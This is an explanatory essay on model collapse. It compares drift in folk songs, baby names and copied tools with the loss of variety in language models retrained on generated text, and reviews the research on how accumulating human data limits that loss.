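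To see the effect in real prose, Riis used trigram models, which choose each word based on the two before it. After "Sherlock Holmes", the model finds every word that followed the name in its corpus and picks one at random, weighted by how often it followed. If the two words never appear together in the corpus, the model uses only the last one, and if that fails, it uses overall word frequencies. Riis trained these models on the works of three authors and replaced the whole corpus with generated text twelve times.

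| Author | Words in the original corpus | Different words | Vocabulary that survived | Three-word sequences that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 4,013,000 | 55,000 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Jane Austen | 601,000 | 14,000 | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Charles Darwin | 356,000 | 15,600 | 40.8% | 16.5% |

More than half of each author's vocabulary disappeared. The theorem on drift doesn't strictly apply to these runs, because a trigram model's choices depend on context, but the losses are of a plausible size. By the formula for single words, a word with one copy has a 14 per cent chance of surviving twelve generations, and a word with ten copies has a 77 per cent chance. Suresh and colleagues tested that formula on models that also use context, generating a million tokens of Wikipedia-like text in each generation, and it still closely predicted the number of surviving words.

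Three-word sequences disappear faster because a sequence can't be more common than its rarest word, and is usually much rarer. When a sequence disappears, the model can often still write all three words, but it has lost the author's particular way of combining them. It falls back on shorter contexts, which many other phrases share, and Riis argues that this makes distinctive prose generic.

Drift can remove errors as well as material worth keeping. In a pilot run, Riis scattered misspellings through Austen's text, and repeated copying reduced them and strengthened the standard spellings. It also removed rare words that Austen had spelled correctly. Drift affects misspellings and rare words in the same way because it depends only on how many copies of each there are.

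Riis also ran versions that replaced a quarter or half of the corpus each time, and more than 80 per cent of the vocabulary survived in all of them. According to the theorem, though, replacing half the corpus should cause most of the loss that full replacement does. These runs are hard to reconcile with that, so they aren't a reliable guide to how much partial replacement helps.

Counting models give no probability to a word that is missing from their corpus, so a word that disappears once cannot return. Neural networks usually give some probability to things missing from their training data. When Gilestro compared small trained networks with the Wright–Fisher model, those that spread probability out lost variety more slowly than drift would predict, and those that concentrated it lost variety faster.

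### New names for old

The model so far leaves out invention, but singers do make up new verses, and parents make up new names. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes the standard way to add invention. In each generation, each learner has a small chance μ of producing something entirely new, and otherwise copies someone at random. Researchers call this the neutral model because no variant is better than any other.

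With innovation, diversity no longer falls to zero. Let F be the chance that two randomly chosen copies match. They can match only if neither is new, which has a chance of (1 − μ)². If so, they match when they come from the same parent, or from two different parents who already matched. Once new variants appear as fast as old ones disappear, F stays the same from one generation to the next, so

F = (1 − μ)² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × F]

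where N is the number of individuals, the M of the earlier formulas. For a small μ and a large N, the solution is close to

F = 1 / (1 + 2Nμ)

F and diversity settle at levels that depend only on Nμ, the number of new variants that appear in each generation. If one new variant appears per generation, F settles at about one-third and diversity at about two-thirds. This holds both for twenty singers who together invent one verse per generation and for a corpus of 100,000 words that gains one new word per generation, though the corpus takes far longer to reach those levels.

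However, innovation doesn't bring back lost variants. Singers in a village can keep inventing verses and know as many as ever, yet have forgotten every verse their grandparents sang. To tell whether a tradition is preserving its material, one has to check which variants survive as well as how many there are.

Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, had already tried the neutral model on American baby names. They took the thousand most common boys' names and girls' names from each decade of the twentieth century. Individual names came and went. Mildred was the ninth most common girls' name in the 1900s and had dropped out of the top thousand by the 1990s, when Ashley, which had not made the list before the 1950s, was first. The overall pattern hardly changed, though. In every decade a few names were extremely popular and a great many were rare, in proportions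 that roughly followed a power law:

P(v) = C / v^α

P(v) is the proportion of names with frequency v, and C and α are constants fitted to the data. This α is unrelated to Riis's replacement fraction.

In Hahn and Bentley's simulation, each new baby copied the name of a random baby from the previous step, except for a few who received new names. After the researchers chose the best of several innovation rates, the simulated name frequencies matched the real ones very closely. The model could also explain why girls' names were more varied than boys', since about 2.3 new girls' names entered the list for every 10,000 births, compared with 1.6 new boys' names.

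The average frequency of 99 boys' names that first made the list in the 1910s stayed about the same over the century, while the differences between their frequencies grew. Drift would produce this pattern, because each name's expected share stays constant while its actual share tends to move further from that value over time.

Bentley and colleagues extended the model to patents and to pottery from farming settlements in the Merzbach valley in Germany, where potters used 35 kinds of decoration over about four centuries from 5300 BC. The pottery fitted the model well overall, but the model predicted a steeper power law in larger settlements than in smaller ones, and the slopes were nearly the same. The researchers concluded that potters in the different settlements had copied from each other and formed a single population. This is plausible, since the settlements lay along little more than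 a kilometre of river, but they proposed it only after seeing the result. With patents, the simulation could not reproduce the observed slopes, possibly because the law requires inventors to cite earlier patents.

### Why a good fit does not prove drift

Many processes produce a few very common variants and a long tail of rare ones. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that geneticists have often struggled to tell drift from selection using the frequencies of variants. For example, if people's preferences keep changing so that each variant is favoured for a while, the frequencies can look the same as under drift. *Random copying in space* notes that the evidence for random copying of baby names comes mostly from matching distributions of this kind.

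Rare variants can help distinguish between the explanations. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, used a complete record of Australian baby names instead of only the most popular ones. They found that researchers who study only popular variants can infer the wrong process. A model in which parents tend to avoid new names reproduced the whole Australian distribution.

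Tracking names over time reveals more than their overall distribution does. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021) estimated how the growth of an American name depends on how common it already is. Names below a certain frequency tended to spread, and more common ones tended to decline. Under drift, a name's expected growth would be zero at every frequency, and the analysis rejected this with a p-value below 0.0001. So parents don't copy names purely at random, although earlier studies of the overall distribution could not reject drift.

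Drift and selection can also act on the same material in different proportions. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), a review, describes a study of English past tenses that found selection in favour of some irregular forms, but stronger drift in rarer words. This fits the Wright–Fisher model, in which drift is stronger when M is small. When speakers choose between "dived" and "dove", M is the number of times people use that verb, so rarer verbs have a smaller M.

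This means that counting the versions in a song collection can't show whether singers copied at random. Researchers would need to know which versions were becoming more common, and the dates in collectors' notebooks are often a poor guide to that. Janssen and colleagues avoided both problems with the Dutch songs by basing their case against pure drift on the properties of individual phrases.

### Copying measurements

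A verse is either one version or another, but the pitch of a note or the length of a tool varies by degree. Two simple models of how chance changes such measurements at first seem to conflict, because the values become more alike in one and spread apart in the other.

The numbers converge when a program repeatedly fits a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, to its own output. Two numbers describe such a curve completely, its mean and its standard deviation, or spread. The program draws n values from the curve, calculates their mean and spread, and uses these to define the next curve. Suresh and colleagues prove that the spread eventually shrinks to zero. The chance that it is still above some small value ε after t generations is at most

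(σ₀ / ε) × e^(−t/(4n − 1))

where σ₀ is the spread at the start. The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to n.

One reason for the shrinkage is that the values in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore too small. For a sample of n values, it is on average 1 − 1/n times the true variance. Diversity shrinks by the same factor in the Wright–Fisher model. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) describes repeated Gaussian fitting as a continuous counterpart of that model.

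Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the error, but the spread still goes to zero. Each generation now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly one, and long products of such factors usually shrink. Suppose the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. One of each leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. The variance grows enough in a few chains to hold the average steady, while it shrinks in nearly all the others. With 100 values per generation, the spread typically halves in about 140 generations.

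The mean also drifts. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk whose steps are shorter when the samples are larger. In the Gaussian case, the steps also shorten as the spread shrinks, so the mean eventually settles, usually away from its starting value.

Measurements spread apart in a model that the archaeologists Jelmer Eerkens and Carl Lipo published in 2005, which Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012) set out and test in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*. People usually can't see a difference of less than about 3 per cent between the lengths of two lines, so someone who copies a tool by eye will make small errors without noticing. Eerkens and Lipo simulated ten separate chains of toolmakers, each of whom copied the previous maker's tool with a random error of about 3 per cent. The average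 size across the chains stayed the same, but some chains drifted towards larger tools and others towards smaller ones. If the first tool has size X₀ and the typical error is s, the variance between chains after t copies is

X₀² × [(1 + s²)^t − 1]

With an error of 3 per cent in each copy, the typical difference from the average is about 9.5 per cent of the original size after ten successive copies and 31 per cent after a hundred.

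The two results are compatible because the Gaussian model measures variety within one lineage, while the toolmaking model measures differences between lineages. Each toolmaking chain has only one tool per generation, so it has no internal variety to lose. Separate Gaussian chains also grow apart. When Suresh and colleagues started 25 of them from the same curve, the means settled at different values. Isolated villages of singers would also grow apart as each lost its internal variety. If 30 per cent of the singers in each of many villages know a verse, drift will eventually make it the only version in about 30 per cent of the villages and eliminate it in the rest.

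Copying error is also a different process from drift. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* points out that nobody in the toolmaking model chooses at random whom to copy.

Kempe and colleagues tested the model with 200 people in 20 chains of ten. Each participant saw the previous person's picture of a handaxe, a prehistoric stone tool, on a tablet and resized a second picture to match it. The typical error was 3.4 per cent, close to the assumed figure, and sizes in different chains diverged about as much as the formula predicted. In half the chains, though, the picture that people adjusted started out larger than the one they were copying, and they tended to stop shrinking it too soon, so the average handaxe size in those chains grew by more than chance would explain. In the terms used for songs, this is transmission bias, and it arose solely from the way people did the task.

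There has also been some confusion about whether the model predicts that copied objects will shrink. A later version by Marcus Hamilton and Briggs Buchanan predicted that they would. Kempe and colleagues reply that objects do get smaller in most chains, but grow so large in a few that the average size doesn't change, much as a few Gaussian chains with high variance by chance keep the average variance from falling. *Reconciling and Reassessing the Accumulated Copying Error Model's Population‐Level Predictions* (2020) adds that the standard predictions apply only to an idealised case with infinitely many separate chains and no limit on object size.

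Real handaxes could vary only so much in size, since people had to hold and use them. Kempe and colleagues compared the copying error they had measured with the variation among 2,601 handaxes from a tradition that lasted more than a million years. They found that the handaxes varied less than they would have if copying errors had simply accumulated, so something must have limited the variation. Perhaps makers discarded tools that didn't work well, or copied the typical size instead of a single example.

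## What happens to language models trained on the text of earlier models?

Language models trained on the text of earlier models usually produce less varied text, and in some experiments they eventually produce nonsense. The damage depends on how much human writing stays in the training data, what kind of generated text is added, and how the models generate it. The models in public use have become far more capable, even though a growing part of the web is now machine-written.

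### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the next model's training set, so that each model learns a more distorted version of the original data. In early collapse, a model loses the rare items in the tail of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Shumailov and colleagues trace both stages to three errors that build up over the generations.

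The first is statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples. This is drift, and Shumailov and colleagues consider it the primary error. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyses a simple language model in which this is the only error, and proves that the model always collapses if each generation trains only on generated text.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data. Suppose the data form two separate humps and the model can only produce a single bell curve. Even with unlimited data, it will place many values in the gap between the humps. If this is the only error, it distorts the data only once, because the next model can copy a single bell curve perfectly.

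Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others or minimise a penalty that doesn't quite match the goal. It would remain even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them.

Expressivity and approximation errors are transmission bias when they push in the same direction each time. But some training errors are random. For example, two runs with different random starting values produce slightly different models, and these differences have no consistent direction, much like the toolmakers' small copying errors.

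The settings used to generate a model's text can also cause transmission bias. If they favor likely tokens, they shift the corpus in the same direction in every generation. The best-known experiment on model collapse used a setting that strongly favored likely tokens.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial collection of the same size, on which they trained the next model. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times. Because training from scratch is expensive, every generation started from a pre-trained model, which had already learned from a good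 deal of human English.

They tested each model on real Wikipedia text and reported its perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M scored 115 before training on the articles and 34 afterwards.

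The perplexity of models trained only on generated text rose by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62. In a second version, every generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original data, and the models got only slightly worse. The second version also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the smaller decline may not be entirely due to the original data.

The team published samples that all continue the same passage about medieval church towers. The first model produced text about revival architecture with muddled dates, and the next model's text placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation the text was a list of languages, and by the ninth it described jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

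The researchers used the first model to measure how predictable the later models' output was. More and more of the text was very predictable, but there was also a growing amount that the first model would practically never have produced. The later models had lost rare features of the real data and introduced unlikely ones that were not in it. A strong penalty on repeated phrases doubled perplexity relative to the original and left the models at least as prone to collapse.

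The models generated text by five-way beam search, which keeps the five most likely continuations at every step and outputs the most likely one at the end. In its usual form this involves no random choice, so the same model always continues a passage in the same way. Chance loss of the Wright–Fisher kind can therefore have played little part in generating the text. Repeatedly choosing likely continuations would be expected to produce the shift towards predictable text. Although finite samples are central to the paper's theory, its language-model experiment is mainly evidence of transmission bias.

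### Wording narrows, meaning hardly does

Guo, Shang and colleagues (not the Guo, Wu and Yiu who followed English verbs) measured which kinds of variety disappear. Their 2023 paper, *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, retrained a somewhat larger model, OPT-350M, for six generations on three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the model, and only the first learned from human writing.

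The score for variety in wording is the percentage of a text's three-word sequences that are distinct. The score for sentence structure measures how much computer-generated diagrams of the sentences' grammar differ from one another. The score for meaning is the average distance between sentences after they are converted into lists of numbers that lie close together when the sentences mean similar things. All the scores run from 0 to 100.

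| Task | Kind of variety | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Sentence structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Sentence structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
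| | Sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Wording became more uniform in all three tasks, and sentence structure did in two, while variety in meaning hardly changed. Sentences also followed from one another less well, which makes the stability in meaning less reassuring, because a text that jumps from subject to subject can score high for variety in meaning.

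The team concludes that variety falls fastest in the most creative task, story writing. Their figures for sentence structure support this, but those for wording don't. Most of the loss in the stories came when the first model was trained on human writing. Over the next five generations, the score for variety of wording fell by 5.6 points in the stories and by 19.3 in the news summaries. The settings used to generate the text may explain the difference, though the tasks differ in other ways too. For stories, the software chose each token from the likeliest ones that together made up 90 per cent of the probability. For news the figure was 10 per cent, so the models came close to always picking the likeliest token.

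The abstracts show how a common feature of real text can come to dominate generated text. Many real abstracts in the collection include a link to code or data, and after a few generations the models were adding link after link to a single abstract.

Perplexity rose in the Wikipedia experiment but fell in this one, from 14.1 to 2.70 for stories. Guo, Shang and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the models were fitting generated text too closely and losing the tail of the distribution. Perplexity can therefore rise in one chain and fall in another while both lose variety.

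### Can one per cent of generated text do harm?

These experiments trained most generations on generated text alone, which no developer needs to do. A more realistic case is a large corpus of human writing that contains a small amount of generated text. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that even 1 per cent generated text can be enough to cause collapse.

Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a program learns to predict a number from a set of measurements. The generated examples follow a slightly wrong rule. When there are many more examples than measurements, the program's error on real data is approximately

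error ≈ σ² × d/n + s² × c²

where σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of measurements, n is the number of examples, s is the generated share and c² is how far the wrong rule is from the true one. More examples shrink the first term but not the second. No amount of data averages out the wrong rule, because all the generated examples share it. In this respect it acts like a bias that every singer in a village has.

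Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that the error stops falling as the training set grows. The error needn't rise, and it may level off at a very low value. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 measurements. If 10 per cent of the examples are generated, the second term is 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 10,000 examples. If 1 per cent are generated, the second term is 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall that low until there are a million examples. If the generated examples follow the true rule, c² is zero and the second term disappears.

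The team also trained GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, on simple children's stories mixed with imitations that another GPT-2 had written. Moderate shares of imitations delayed the models' improvement. The researchers expect improvement would eventually stop or become very slow, but the experiment didn't reach that point. The "real" stories also came from a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, so the experiment compared one model's stories with another's imitations of them.

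Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested far larger amounts of text. They trained more than a thousand models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on as many as 200 billion tokens. Some of the text came straight from the web, and some was web pages that a model had rephrased in clearer English or as questions and answers. The rest was imitation textbook material that a model wrote from only keywords or an outline.

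With large training sets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same average penalty on held-out text five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Textbook-style text alone was clearly worse than web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbook-style text was also worse. A mixture with one-third overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

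A model rephrasing a page keeps most of what a person wrote, while a model writing a textbook chapter has to make up most of it. In the regression formula, rephrased text probably has a small c², and the benefit of its cleaner English may outweigh the harm from its errors. So the percentage of generated text isn't enough to predict the harm. But Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training, so their result doesn't show what would happen if the next model rephrased the rephrased pages.

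Whether a model collapses also depends on the source of the generated text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In one example, a model trains entirely on generated text and doesn't collapse, because the model that produced the text had learned only from stable sources.

### Why some starting texts hold up better

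Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested whether some human writing survives retraining better than other writing. In each generation they trained a model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 4,000 texts drawn from a growing pool. They then added the model's posts and new human posts to the pool in a fixed ratio. They repeated this for 20 generations.

In chains that started from tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when one-sixteenth of the added posts were model-generated. Losses grew as that share rose, then levelled off at about half. Results differed for other collections. One set of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, while another lost little of either. Results for Wikipedia were worst at intermediate shares, which the researchers tentatively attributed to an interaction between the models' biases and the human text.

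To find out what made the difference, they sorted the tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran two chains from each. Clusters with varied wording lost more quality and more variety in meaning. Clusters of high-quality text lost less of both. Clusters with varied meaning kept more of their quality but, across all the data, no more of their variety in meaning.

Drift can't fully explain the effect of varied wording. A corpus with many rare words has more of them to lose, but Kovač and colleagues measured losses of quality and meaning, not of words. Their results are also correlations between clusters that differed in many ways. Another language model graded the quality, so the results leave out any decline it missed.

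In a further test, they trained each model on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together. Of the 21 statistically significant links between the starting text and the later losses, only three were between different kinds of text. Tweets can apparently degrade without encyclopaedia articles degrading too, at least in small models.

The chains also changed the political leaning of tweets by American senators. Very left-wing and very right-wing collections became more moderate. Moderately left-wing ones moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones ended up on the left. This looks more like a transmission bias that pulls every chain towards a point somewhat left of centre than like drift alone, which would have no preferred direction.

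### Eight meanings of "collapse"

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some papers used several without saying so. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| What counts as collapse | An example |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Perplexity on human text jumps from 34 to 500 |
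| Error on real data rises at all | It goes from 34 to 35 |
| Error on real data grows without limit | It is higher in every generation, with no ceiling |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | All the generated stories are nearly the same |
| More data help less than they should | Doubling the corpus barely improves the model |
| Distinct kinds of material vanish or merge | A model trained on verse and prose writes only a blend of the two |
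| Rare material disappears | The word "dreamt" no longer occurs |
| False material appears | Jackrabbits have blue tails |

Two groups can therefore disagree about the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly retrained a program that generates pictures of faces, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Because the error had stopped rising, Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the same graph showed that adding generated data to the old data, instead of replacing the old data, avoids collapse. Both descriptions of the graph are correct. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't favour any one definition, but they are not entirely neutral, because Schaeffer is a co-author of the Gerstgrasser paper.

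Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the Wikipedia experiment, in the version that Shumailov's group first released in 2023. The error on real text rose, fell again and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above its starting level. They conclude that the models did collapse in the sense of producing false material, but that error did not grow without limit and rare material was not lost. The conclusion about rare material is debatable, because later models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as they would if rare material were being lost.

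Even the simple bell-curve chain gives different answers. When a program repeatedly fits a curve to n of its own values, using the corrected formula for the variance, the average squared distance between the current mean and the original one after t generations is

t × σ₀² / n

where σ₀² is the original variance. This grows without limit. With 100 values per generation, it equals the original variance after 100 generations. But a few extreme chains account for the growth, and in a typical one the mean settles. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* argues that the typical chain matters more, since a developer trains one line of models and can't average over thousands. *Context Collapse* (2026) also prefers results that hold for almost every chain to results about averages, and still counts at least eight definitions in use.

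The timescale also depends on how collapse is defined. If copying is purely random, the number of generations until total collapse, when only one variant remains, is proportional to the size of the corpus multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But under the same random copying, a word that appears only once has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first generation.

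Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect error to rise catastrophically in models trained on a mixture of old and new text. They do expect some rare material to disappear, but don't know how much or how quickly.

### The web and the models in use

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web taken between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a public archive that also supplied the web text in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. They used a detection program to look for signs that AI had written or substantially edited each page. The program found such signs on 10 per cent of the pages in the July 2026 sample, and on 35 per cent of the pages in that sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

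The lower figure is a better guide to what a developer would collect in bulk, since the web still contains many old pages. The higher one is less certain. According to the Pew Research Center, which published the study, the researchers could read a date on only 10 to 15 per cent of pages, and these are not a random selection. A separate study of newly published websites, by Dolezal and colleagues, also found 35 per cent. The detector also makes mistakes, flagging about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT existed, but that is far too few to explain the rise.

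Generated text is spread unevenly across the web. In early 2026 the detector flagged about 9 per cent of pages on .com addresses but only about 1 per cent on .edu and .gov addresses, so developers can still find large bodies of mostly human writing.

Words that AI models favour have also become more common on the web. In pages published since ChatGPT's release, the combined frequency of a group of these words, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", rose from about 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. Nearly all of that increase had happened by early 2024, although the share of AI-written pages has more than doubled since. Perhaps newer models use these words less. The shift comes from people publishing what models write, so it doesn't show that retraining has changed the models.

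Models have nevertheless kept improving. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model the company offers under these two names is better than its predecessors at coding and reasoning. During testing, it solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

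This rules out the idea that generated text on the web has already made leading models worse overall. The text could still be doing some damage that larger models and better training outweigh. To measure any such damage, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without generated text, as Kang and colleagues did on a smaller scale.

Success in mathematics and physics doesn't show whether models have lost variety, because a model can solve every problem correctly and still never use a rare word or an unusual sentence structure. More varied training data doesn't always produce better models, either. Of the texts Kang and colleagues compared, ordinary web text covered the widest range of words but didn't produce the best models.

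## What keeps rare material alive in a song tradition or a line of models?

Rare verses and phrases survive longest where learners can return to an old copy or learn from many people. Both safeguards protect well against chance losses but much less against a bias that all the learners share, and neither helps if the last teacher dies and nobody has kept a copy.

### Printed words and unprinted tunes

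Later research gives print a much larger role in song transmission than Sharp did. He pictured country singers learning mainly by ear. David Atkinson writes in *Textual Authority and the Sources of Variance* that as many as 90 per cent of the English and Scottish songs collected from singers may also have appeared in cheap print, such as broadsides. Atkinson and Roud, in *Street Ballads in Nineteenth-Century Britain, Ireland, and North America*, hold that professional writers composed most of the songs, which then reached the public in print.

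The overlap doesn't prove that singers learned from the sheets, because printers also took songs from singers. Wehse, in *Broadside Ballad and Folksong*, thinks songs more often went from singers to printers than the other way. A publisher could save a writer's fee by printing a song that people already sang, and sell it as new in another part of the country.

Either way, singers with a written copy could look up a verse they had forgotten. Wehse describes sellers singing a ballad aloud in the street, and buyers taking the sheet home to learn the words. People who couldn't read could listen to someone who could, and broadsides hung on the walls of alehouses and homes. Palmer (1996) records that the collector Frank Kidson advised other collectors not to ignore ballad sheets, because the sheets held the words of many songs that singers knew only in fragments.

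Print was an imperfect record, though. Most broadsides of "The Bold Princess Royal" have the ship meet pirates on 14 February, but at least one gives the date as 6 January. In "The Fatal Ramillies", the battleship has a crew of 720, 770 or 1,770, depending on the printed version. Atkinson thinks printers made some of these changes on purpose, perhaps because they had heard the song sung differently.

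The sheets rarely included music, so singers learned nearly all the tunes by ear. If print kept songs from changing, tunes should have changed more than words, and ballad scholars commonly hold that they did. This is only weak evidence, because words and tunes differ in many other ways. Two widely collected songs with no known printed version, "Lord Randal" and "The Maid Freed from the Gallows", are highly repetitive and so easy to remember. This suggests that songs with less repetition needed print more.

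### Adding text instead of replacing it

Printing a new broadside didn't destroy the old ones. Similarly, developers who add generated text to a corpus can keep the human writing, a practice known as accumulation.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared accumulation with replacement in small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. The first model trained on about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of stories of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch on either that set alone (replacement) or the original stories and every set generated so far (accumulation). With replacement, prediction error on held-out stories rose over the generations, and by the eighth a model was producing nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or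 fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so none of the training data was human writing.

The accumulating models also had more text to learn from, which might have explained their success. To check, the team ran chains in which the generated set grew just as fast but replaced all the earlier text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the old text has a benefit beyond adding to the amount of text.

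Linear regression shows why. In each generation a program receives n new examples with d measurements each, and fits a rule to them. The next examples follow the fitted rule, plus random noise with variance σ². If new examples replace the old ones, the average error of the t-th model is

σ² × d/(n − d − 1) × t

If they accumulate, it is

σ² × d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The t-th batch of examples makes up 1/t of the data when it arrives, so its random errors move the fitted rule only 1/t as far as they would if the batch replaced the earlier data. Because the error is measured as a square, the batch adds only 1/t² as much to it. If each generated set instead replaces the old data and is larger than the last, the terms are 1/t, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the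 first model's.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing generated set | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1 per cent of the accumulated data is original, but the error has almost stopped growing. *Context Collapse* proves that the error stays bounded in almost every such chain, not only on average.

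The same sum limits drift in a model that only counts words. Under accumulation, all the later generations together add at most 64 per cent as much variance to a word's share as one generation of replacement does. A word that appears once in the original corpus can't disappear from the corpus, because that copy is kept.

But the proof assumes that the errors are random. If every model instead writes values that are too high by the same amount, b, the total error after 100 generations of replacement is 99b. Under accumulation it is b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2b, so the shared bias grows much more slowly but does not stop growing.

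Rare features can disappear even when the error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained programs to generate pictures of faces, those trained on accumulating data still varied major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

### When the training sample can't grow

Accumulation requires more computation with each model, because the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first. To limit this, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested a scheme in which all the data go into a growing pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size.

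They first confirmed the benefit of full accumulation in several new settings. When a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to all the values so far, with n new values per generation, the average variance settles at

σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where σ₀² is the original variance. With 100 values per generation, about 98 per cent of the variance remains for good, instead of shrinking towards zero as it does under replacement.

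In five settings, including language-model training, models trained on fixed-size samples did worse than those trained under full accumulation and better than those trained under replacement. Their error usually levelled off, likely because a rare phrase missing from one sample stays in the pool, and a later sample may include it. The chance of this falls as the pool grows. When the pool holds ten equal batches, a sample the size of one batch has a 10 per cent chance of including any particular passage from the original corpus.

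Kazdan and colleagues also asked whether the number of human examples matters more than their share of the data. They trained Google's Gemma 2 2B model on many mixtures of human and generated answers. The number of human examples explained 59 per cent of the variation in the results, compared with 34 per cent for their share. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding about a thousand generated ones helped. With more human examples, adding generated ones almost always hurt, and removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the human data. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show how the mixtures would affect a chain of models.

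### One human example in every round

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) report that adding at least one outside example in every round of retraining prevents collapse in simple statistical models. *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?*, a June 2026 article about the study on a French science site, made the broader claim that a single human example in a vast amount of artificial data is enough.

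To illustrate the result, suppose a program flips a simulated coin M times, with a chance p of heads, then sets p to the share of heads and repeats. This is the Wright–Fisher model with two variants, so p eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. Suppose instead that each round also includes one flip of a real, fair coin. If p has fallen to 0, the real coin will eventually land heads, and p will rise again.

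One real flip can matter even among a million simulated ones. A larger M weakens the real flip's influence, but it weakens drift in the same proportion, so the balance between them doesn't change.

Preventing permanent collapse is not the same as keeping the model accurate. If the real coin's chance of heads is q and each round includes m real flips, the formula that Jangjoo and colleagues derive implies that, in the long run, p typically differs from q by

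√(q(1 − q)/(2m + 1))

With one flip of a fair coin per round, p varies between 0 and 1 and is as likely to be near 0 or 1 as near one half. With 100 real flips per round, p typically stays within about 3.5 percentage points of one half.

Adding a single human text to each round of training helps rare material least. If a phrase occurs in one of every 100,000 texts, the added text will contain it about once in 100,000 rounds. To keep rare phrases in a model, developers need enough human text to include them.

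Jangjoo and colleagues caution that the models they analysed work under very different conditions from large neural networks. The French article describes a test on large commercial models as the next step.

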